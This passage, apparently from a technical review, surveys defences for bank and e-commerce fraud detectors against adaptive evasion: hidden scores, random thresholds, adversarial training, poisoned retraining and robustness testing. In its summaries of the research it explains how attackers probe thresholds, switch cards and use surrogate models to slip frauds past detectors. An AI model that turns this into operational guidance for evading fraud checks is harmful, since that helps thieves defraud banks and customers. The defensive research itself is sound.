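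Adding random noise is simpler but weaker. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, point out that an attacker can average it away with more queries. If noise typically shifts a score by half a point, the average of 25 readings is typically off by only a tenth of a point. On an image service, 25 readings cost very little. In payments they might require 25 accounts, so noise that fails in the laboratory could still be useful to a bank. Javeri and colleagues replace the noise with a calculated distortion that points the attacker's estimated gradient in a wrong direction while leaving the top answer unchanged. The calculation uses the model's gradients, which the tree models at many banks don't have. The method also adjusts the probabilities of ten or a thousand image classes, and a fraud detector's single score probably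 leaves much less room for adjustment.

The two methods from 2026 do not change the decision, and neither does the patent's method of swapping scores below the threshold. Fu and colleagues write that their defence "neither helps nor harms" against an attacker who sees only decisions. An ordinary thief with a stolen card is such an attacker. False scores of this kind protect against compromised merchants and intruders in test systems, but they have no effect on the halving search.

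### Changing the detector

Changing the decisions themselves does affect such a thief. Mead and colleagues found in their card simulation that moving the threshold reduced the fraudster's share of the possible profit, but moving it more often than every 16 cards added little benefit. They compared seven intervals between moves, from 1 to 64 cards, with a threshold that stayed fixed for all 200 cards. They ran each version ten times and drew the thresholds from the narrow range in which the classifier neither accepts nor refuses everything.

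On that measure, losing the $50 card price counts as zero, so a fraudster who made $50 when $125 was possible would score (50 + 50) / (125 + 50), or 57%. In one run, the fraudster found the best policy for a threshold of 0.2 after about 100 cards. The fraudster lost that advantage when the threshold moved, and did not find the best policy for 0.19 until about card 180. Mead and colleagues call the overall reduction significant but show its size only in a chart.

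The toy detector suggests why frequent changes have a limited effect. Suppose the bank picks its threshold at random each day from 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The limit for a first payment to a new payee is then €400, €450, €500 or €550, with an average of €475. A thief who always sends €399 passes every day. Sending €449 would pass on three days out of four and earn €337 on average, and larger amounts would earn even less. The thief who sends €399 earns about 16% less than one who knows each day's limit, but the bank can't increase that loss by picking from the same four values every hour instead.

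Random thresholds make outcomes uncertain for honest customers too. With a fixed threshold of 8, a first payment of €450 to a new payee always passes. With the random threshold, it fails on half of all days, and the bank can explain the failure only by the date. Random thresholds would also conflict with the preference for stable, auditable models among banks at the ECB workshop. Retraining on recent fraud is easier to justify, since it can also improve detection. Mead and colleagues suggest switching between different types of model, which could close some gaps completely instead of moving a limit slightly, but they did not test this. FICO says its models include adaptive components that make them harder to learn, but it gives no data.

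### What secrecy adds

A defence that raises the attacker's cost should still do so after the attacker finds out how it works. Judged that way, the measures differ a great deal:

| Measure | What an attacker who knows about it still has to pay |
|---|---|
| Hidden scores, brief decline messages | More probes |
| Delayed answers | Days of waiting, or more accounts at once |
| Limits per card or verified account | More cards or accounts |
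| Limits per device or network | Whatever new identifiers cost, which may be very little |
| Stateful detection | Accounts or rejected probes, if the search is long |
| False scores | More probes at best, and nothing if true decisions are visible |
| Bait | Nothing |
| Random thresholds | A safety margin on every payment |

The defenses in the first three rows are the most robust because they don't require the bank to know who is probing. Bait works only if it is secret, since an attacker who expects it can ignore any score that looks too good. Stateful detectors differ in what they keep secret. Chen and colleagues hide their similarity network, while Blacklight hides only the random values in its hashes. A bank can replace a leaked random value at once, but it would have to retrain a leaked network.

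The strongest measures also work together. An attacker who gets three attempts per card and pays $50 a card would spend about $700 to copy the logistic regression if the detector returns scores, and $13,800 if it returns only decisions. If the attacker gets cards for free, both amounts fall to zero.

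## Training models that resist evasion and measuring the result

Hiding scores and limiting attempts make an attacker's search harder, but they don't remove the detector's weak points. Adversarial training tries to remove them. The bank attacks its own detector, collects the frauds that get through, and trains the model on those examples, labeled as fraud.

### The worst change an attacker could make

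Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average error on past payments as small as possible. Adversarial training adds a simulated attacker who changes each fraud in whatever way makes that error largest:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of J(θ, φ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a raw payment, y is its label, δ is a change to the payment, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The function φ computes the aggregated features, and J measures the model's error. The inner maximum is an evasion attack, and the outer minimum is the defence against it. Researchers who apply this method to fraud detection usually alter only the fraudulent payments, since honest customers have no reason to disguise theirs.

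Nobody can solve this exactly for a large model, so training alternates between the two parts. The program attacks the current model, adds the successful frauds to the training data and updates the model. It then attacks again, because the updated model has different weak points. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of malware detection, notes that adversarial training takes more computation than standard methods because of the repeated attacks.

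Suppose a thief wants to send €600 to a new payee but would accept as little as €350. The toy detector scores the €600 payment at 9 and the €350 payment at 6.5, so the worst allowed change is to send €350, which passes. Raising the points for a new payee from 3 to 4.5 brings the €350 payment to 8. The detector now blocks it, but it also blocks every genuine first payment to a payee between €350 and €500.

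The model stays exposed to anything criminals can do that Δ leaves out. If Δ includes something they can't do, the detector blocks more honest customers' payments to guard against an impossible attack. For example, if Δ let the thief switch off the new-payee flag, the €350 payment would score 3.5, and the detector could block it only by refusing €350 payments to known payees as well.

### Changing the payment before the aggregates

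For the same reason, Δ has to describe raw payments. A model trained on freely edited aggregates would learn to resist many payments that nobody could send.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, built a training loop that avoids this. Most of them worked at the fraud detection company Feedzai. Their method runs as follows:

1. Train gradient-boosted trees on unaltered payments.
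2. Take some of the frauds and change their raw fields, such as the amount, time, location or card.
3. Update the aggregated features to match.
4. Keep the changes that lower the score most, within a limit on their total cost to the attacker.
5. Add the altered frauds to the training data, update the model, and repeat until its performance under attack stops improving.

The third step is simple for totals. If a card's hourly total of 1,200 includes a payment of 100, changing that payment to 50 makes the total 1,150. Changing a payment's time is harder to handle, because different payments then fall within the last hour or day. Recalculating everything in each round would take too long, so Melo and colleagues estimated the new values. They used hourly averages for large groups, such as all payments to a busy merchant, and a separate prediction model for small groups, such as the payments on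 one card.

The attacker's costs were set after interviews with fraud experts, on a scale where making every change in full costs 100. Changing the network costs 3, the location 4, the time up to 18 and the amount up to 26. Switching to a completely different card costs 49. An attacker with a budget of 30 can therefore change the amount and location but can't switch to a completely different card.

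Changing the card was one of the most effective attacks, because the model then uses the new card's counts and totals. A thief can't edit a stolen card's history, but can still change these aggregated features by buying another card with a different history.

The data covered about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, and the test payments came from later weeks than the training payments. Melo and colleagues measured performance as the average share of frauds caught at false-alarm rates between 0% and 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42. Moderate attacks reduced its performance by about 30%, and very aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented these large drops.

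Models trained to resist evasion caught 4% to 7% fewer of the frauds that nobody had altered. From a starting detection rate of 0.42, that means missing two or three more frauds in every hundred. Training against the most powerful attacker wasn't always best, since a model trained with a budget of 30 resisted small changes better than models trained with budgets of 65 or 82.

The test attacks used the same kinds of changes, at the same assumed costs, as the training attacks. Melo and colleagues call the costs illustrative. A criminal who gets cards for free would have a very different Δ, and the results don't show how well the model would resist such an attacker.

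### Fake purchases on Taobao

An earlier study, *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019), tested a neural network that the Chinese shopping site Taobao was already using to detect fake purchases, which sellers pay for to raise their products in the rankings. Some of the network's inputs count how often the buyer interacted with each category of goods over the past month, for example by adding an item to the shopping cart.

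These inputs are aggregated features, but here the attacker can easily raise them because the buyer is working for the seller. Malicious service providers already ran scripts that browsed other items before a fake purchase to make the buyer look more human. Guo and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker add interactions but not remove any. The table shows the lowest average precision under any of these attacks. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of frauds a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

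| Interactions added per fraud | Original detector | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 0.726 | 0.879 |
| 20 | 0.434 | 0.876 |
| 30 | 0.238 | 0.875 |
| 50 | not tested | 0.859 |

With a different limit on the changes, average precision fell to 0.205. The changes were small compared with normal activity. Frauds with any recorded interactions had 377 on average, and adding 20 more got 54% of them past the original detector.

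Adversarial training recovered nearly all of the lost performance and barely reduced performance on unaltered data. Guo and colleagues trained the model with a fast, fairly weak attack and tested it with two stronger ones, so its robustness extended beyond the attack used in training. However, all the attacks worked by adding interactions. The study didn't test a seller who responds by hiring buyers with long, genuine shopping histories.

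It also gives little indication of how many probes an attacker needs. One of the two strongest attacks needs no knowledge of the network, but at each step it may need the score for one more interaction in every category. A seller who sees only whether a purchase counts towards the rankings couldn't run it in that form. Taobao nevertheless adopted the training method for its live detector in November 2018.

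### Artificial frauds and poisoned retraining

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti, Carminati and colleagues (2023) studied a detector that keeps retraining during the attack. They used an Italian bank's data, in which most of the frauds were synthetic. Their attacker uses a surrogate model to prepare payments, as in the 2020 study by Carminati and colleagues, and steals from 30 customers over two months. Every week or two, the bank retrains its model on recent payments. Any fraud the detector accepts goes into the training data as a genuine payment, and the attacker then tries larger amounts.

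The attacker therefore poisons the model without access to the training set, because the bank itself adds the mislabeled frauds. This weakens the argument in Lunghi and colleagues' 2023 survey for treating poisoning as a minor danger. A few payments still have little effect on the model as a whole, but they have more effect on features computed from one victim's history.

The defence adds artificial frauds to the training data:

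1. Train the detector as usual.
2. Take random genuine payments and keep their amount and time, but replace the receiving account, the internet connection and the session with new ones.
3. Recompute the aggregated features and find the altered payments that the detector accepts.
4. Put these in the training data with the label "fraud" and train the detector again.

A careful thief can copy a customer's usual amounts and times, but has to send the money to their own account. A detector trained with this method relies more on the details that the thief can't copy. In one of the paper's examples, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account became a transfer of the same amount, at the same second, to a Spanish account over a different network.

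The table shows the average amount stolen from the 30 customers when the bank retrained every two weeks. The white-box attacker uses the hardened detector itself as the surrogate.

| Detector | Black-box, ordinary training | Black-box, artificial frauds added | White-box, artificial frauds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,300 | €102,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €3,800 | €89,000 |
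| Support vector machine (a linear model) | €291,000 | €25,000 | €247,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €326,000 |
| Active learning | €53,000 | €49,000 | €207,000 |

XGBoost improved most, with losses falling by 99% to €1,300. But the same detector lost €102,000 to the white-box attacker, 76% less than with ordinary training. The result can therefore depend heavily on what the tester lets the attacker know.

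The 6% improvement for the active learning system may be chance, because each figure averages a small number of runs with randomly chosen victims. Paladini and colleagues also tested an anomaly detector, which brought no consistent benefit. With one version, black-box losses ranged from 19% lower to 46% higher, and they attribute such swings mainly to the choice of victims. The reductions of over 90% are too large to be explained by the choice of victims.

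They also tried generic adversarial training on the neural network, using the fast gradient sign method from image research. This raised black-box losses by 13% and lowered white-box losses by 6%. Training the same network on the artificial frauds reduced black-box losses by 57%. This is good evidence that Δ should describe payments a thief could send.

The defence raised false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. The detectors already flagged 4.4% to 9.4% of genuine payments without it. At a bank that handles a million payments a day and has staff to review 10,000, that is at least 44,000 false alarms a day. The bank would have to raise the threshold for flagging payments, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the protection would remain.

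The artificial frauds mainly helped the detectors catch a thief's first attempts. Once a payment got through, the thefts could grow faster than before. In one grey-box test against the support vector machine, the weekly increase in stolen money rose from 83% to 256%, although the total stolen still fell by 68%.

Retraining more often didn't reliably help. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave similar results in most tests, but a white-box attacker stole almost twice as much from the neural network when it retrained weekly. Every simulated detector retrained, so it is hard to separate the growth caused by poisoning from the growth caused by the attacker's plan to increase the amounts. The simulation also lets thefts from a customer continue until the detector flags one. In practice, a customer who noticed the missing money would complain, and the bank could correct the labels before the next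 retraining. Regular retraining is therefore safer when the bank waits for complaints about recent payments, but waiting delays the model's learning about new fraud.

In his doctoral thesis, Lunghi generated artificial frauds in another way. Using industrial data, he modelled how fraudsters behave, including how little they know about the cards they steal, and created extra training examples from the model. His two methods performed about as well as the best existing ways of adding examples of a rare class.

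### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Taobao, Feedzai and Italian studies date from 2019 to 2023. More recent work supports adversarial training but also shows how narrow its protection can be. In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues compared adversarial training with an ensemble of models and with input validation, and found it the strongest of the three. But they trained the neural network against the same attack, at the same strength, that they used in the test, which favours the defence because a real attacker may choose a different method.

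*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) trained three types of credit risk model for peer-to-peer lending against several kinds of attack, then tested them against each kind. Training helped substantially when the test attack matched the training attack. Training on randomly corrupted inputs gave less protection than training on gradient-based attacks, and that protection carried over less to other attacks. The more complex models lost little accuracy on ordinary loans. The paper recommends training on a mixture of attacks, since a lender can't know which one it will face.

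Input validation, which clipped any number more than three standard deviations from the average, did badly in *FraudBench*, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that it was not a reliable defence. Clipping can stop extreme values, but a thief can lower a payment from €600 to €499 without sending one.

Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model, don't solve the problem either. They are neural networks pretrained on many tables, and they read labelled examples along with each new record. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that they usually outperformed other models on unaltered data but were generally easier to evade than the most robust of those models, STG, which was also the most robust in the *TabularBench* loan test.

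### Features, trees and monotonic limits

A bank can also choose inputs and model types that make evasion harder. The most direct way is to rely on features the attacker can't control. The Taobao detector uses some of these, including a suspicion score based on past links between buyers and items. In *FRAUD-RLA*, hidden customer and terminal aggregates protected the random forest but not the neural network.

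These features may separate fraud from genuine payments less well than the features they replace, and criminals may find a way to control them. A thief who takes over the customer's phone appears to be using a familiar device, and one who switches cards gets a new history.

Robust training for tree ensembles chooses each tree's questions by how well they would detect fraud in the worst case, when thieves adjust their payments to evade them. Suppose a tree can ask either "is the amount over €500?" or "is the receiving account less than a week old?", and both flag the same number of genuine payments. The first flags 90 of 100 past frauds and the second flags 70, so ordinary training chooses the first. But if 60 of those 90 frauds were for amounts just above €500, thieves could take slightly less, and the first question would flag only 30. If they can't easily get older accounts, the second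 would still flag 70, so robust training chooses it. Melo and colleagues reached a similar goal by adversarially training ordinary boosted trees.

A monotonic constraint prevents the fraud score from falling when a chosen feature rises. Without one, a model that saw few large payments in training might block €600 and accept €700, so a thief could evade it by stealing more. With a constraint on the amount, a thief who changes only the amount has to steal less to get a lower score. XGBoost and LightGBM, two common programs for boosted trees, offer this option.

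The constraint also makes the attacker's search more reliable. If the detector blocks every amount above some limit and accepts every amount below it, the attacker can find that limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible amounts, with no isolated range of accepted or blocked amounts to mislead the search. The attacker learns the limit faster, but the detector won't accept any payment above it.

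For some features, both high and low values can be signs of fraud. Card testers send payments of €1, so a model that must treat small amounts as safer than large ones would miss a useful sign of fraud. In the Taobao data, a rule that extra interactions never lower the fraud score would have made the main attack useless. But it would also have prevented the detector from treating a lack of interactions as suspicious, even though 67% of the frauds had no recorded interactions, compared with 4% of genuine purchases.

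### Several models at once

Suppose two models each miss 30% of adaptive frauds, and the bank blocks a payment when either model flags it. If the models' misses are independent, only 9% of these frauds get through. If both models miss the same frauds, 30% still do. In either case, false alarms can rise to as much as the sum of the two models' false alarms.

Experiments by Carminati and colleagues suggest that whether a second model catches frauds that fool the first depends on the attack. Their random forest stopped most frauds fine-tuned to fool a neural network, but payments prepared on a surrogate model often got past all six detectors. Training the second model with a different algorithm on the same data may therefore stop the first kind of attack but do little against the second. Giving it different information, such as the history of the receiving account, probably helps more.

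*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) addresses how to combine such models at Amazon. It covers how to merge risk scores from several modules when fraudsters adapt, and how to choose which orders to send to investigators within a business limit, such as a maximum number of investigations or a maximum amount lost to fraud.

### Fixing the attacker before the test

A claim that a detector "resists 95% of attacks" means little unless the tester specifies which attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides common terms for this, classifying attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning they affect and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In these terms, evasion violates a model's integrity after deployment, while the attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* also affects training, although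 the attacker doesn't control the labels.

For a fraud detector, the four headings could lead to a specification like this one:

| NIST heading | What the tester decides | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of learning | Whether the model retrains during the attack | Retrains every two weeks on payments it accepted |
| Goals | What counts as a success | An accepted payment of at least €200 |
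| Capabilities | Controllable features, feedback and probe budget | Amount, time and payee; decisions only; 300 probes; a new card after each refusal |
| Knowledge | The attacker's data and what they know of the detector | 1,000 genuine payments; features known; parameters unknown |

The attacker's goal in the test needs a minimum amount, because otherwise an attacker can succeed with payments of €4. The tester should also keep the attacker's data separate from the bank's, or the test won't measure how well an outsider would do.

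The tester next measures the evasion rate at several probe budgets, such as 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. At each budget, the tester stops the attacker from learning, has them submit a new batch of frauds, and counts how many pass. An average over the whole attack, like those in *FRAUD-RLA*, would understate how well the attacker does by the end.

The resulting curve shows which defences would help. If the evasion rate is already high at zero probes, as with the surrogate of Carminati and colleagues, limits on probes can't prevent the attack. If the rate starts low and rises steeply after 100 probes, a limit that stops most attackers at 50 is valuable. The best outcome is a curve that stays low, but only if the tester tried more than one attack.

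*AdvBench*, Biarese's 2022–23 master's thesis, shows why testing a detector against one type of attack isn't enough. He adapted five attack methods to bank transfers and compared them with earlier methods against five kinds of model that were retrained every two weeks. Unless attackers knew everything about the detector, they stole far less with gradient-based methods than with methods that used only the surrogate's decisions. He suggests that the gradient-based methods relied on a less accurate surrogate. A bank that tested only gradient-based attacks would have thought its detector was much safer than it was.

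The attacker also has to know about the defence and change tactics in response. If the defence is training on artificial frauds, this could mean finding a receiving account that looks like one the customer might pay. Paladini and colleagues gave their white-box attacker the hardened model but kept the same rules for choosing amounts and times, leaving attacks designed around the defence to future work. In the credit scoring study, protection was strongest against familiar attacks, which suggests that measured protection would be lower in such a test.

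Small tests can also mislead. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true evasion rate could still be about 3%. A tester should repeat the whole attack with different victims and report how much the results vary. The test payments should also be newer than the training payments, as in the Feedzai study, because a bank always applies its model to payments made after training. *FraudBench* splits its data at random, so it doesn't measure how robustness changes over time.

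A test report should give the money lost and the false alarms along with the evasion rate. A detector that accepts 10% of frauds, all of them small, may be better than one that accepts 5%, including the largest. Two detectors can be compared fairly only if they flag the same share of genuine payments, since any detector can lower its evasion rate by flagging more payments.

### When the more robust detector is better

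Suppose such a test compares two invented detectors. Detector A misses 5% of ordinary frauds and 70% of adaptive ones, meaning frauds that someone has shaped to evade it. Detector B, after adversarial training, misses 7% and 20%. If p is the adaptive share of all fraud attempts, the two detectors miss these shares:

A: 0.05(1 − p) + 0.70p

B: 0.07(1 − p) + 0.20p

They are equal when 0.02(1 − p) = 0.50p, which gives p = 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. Ignoring false alarms, B is better when adaptive attackers make more than that share of the attempts.

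| Adaptive share of attempts | Missed by A per 1,000 frauds | Missed by B per 1,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 70 |
| 1% | 57 | 71 |
| 4% | 76 | 75 |
| 10% | 115 | 83 |
| 30% | 245 | 109 |

At the Irish fraud rate, a bank with a million payments a day faces about 100 fraud attempts, so four adaptive attempts a day are enough to make B the better choice. If each successful adaptive fraud takes three times as much money as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to 0.02/1.52, or about 1.3%.

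False alarms can reverse the result. Suppose B raises 1,000 more false alarms a day than A, and each costs the bank €2 in staff time and lost business. With a 10% adaptive share, A misses 11.5 of the day's 100 frauds and B misses 8.3. B's extra false alarms cost €2,000 a day and it stops 3.2 more frauds, so it is worthwhile only if the average missed fraud costs the bank more than €625.

The bank doesn't know p, and p depends on which detector it uses. Shaping a fraud to evade the detector raises its chance of success from 5% to 70% with A, but only from 7% to 20% with B, so criminals have more reason to learn how when the bank uses A. A bank that uses A and sees few adaptive frauds today could see many more once criminals discover how well they work.
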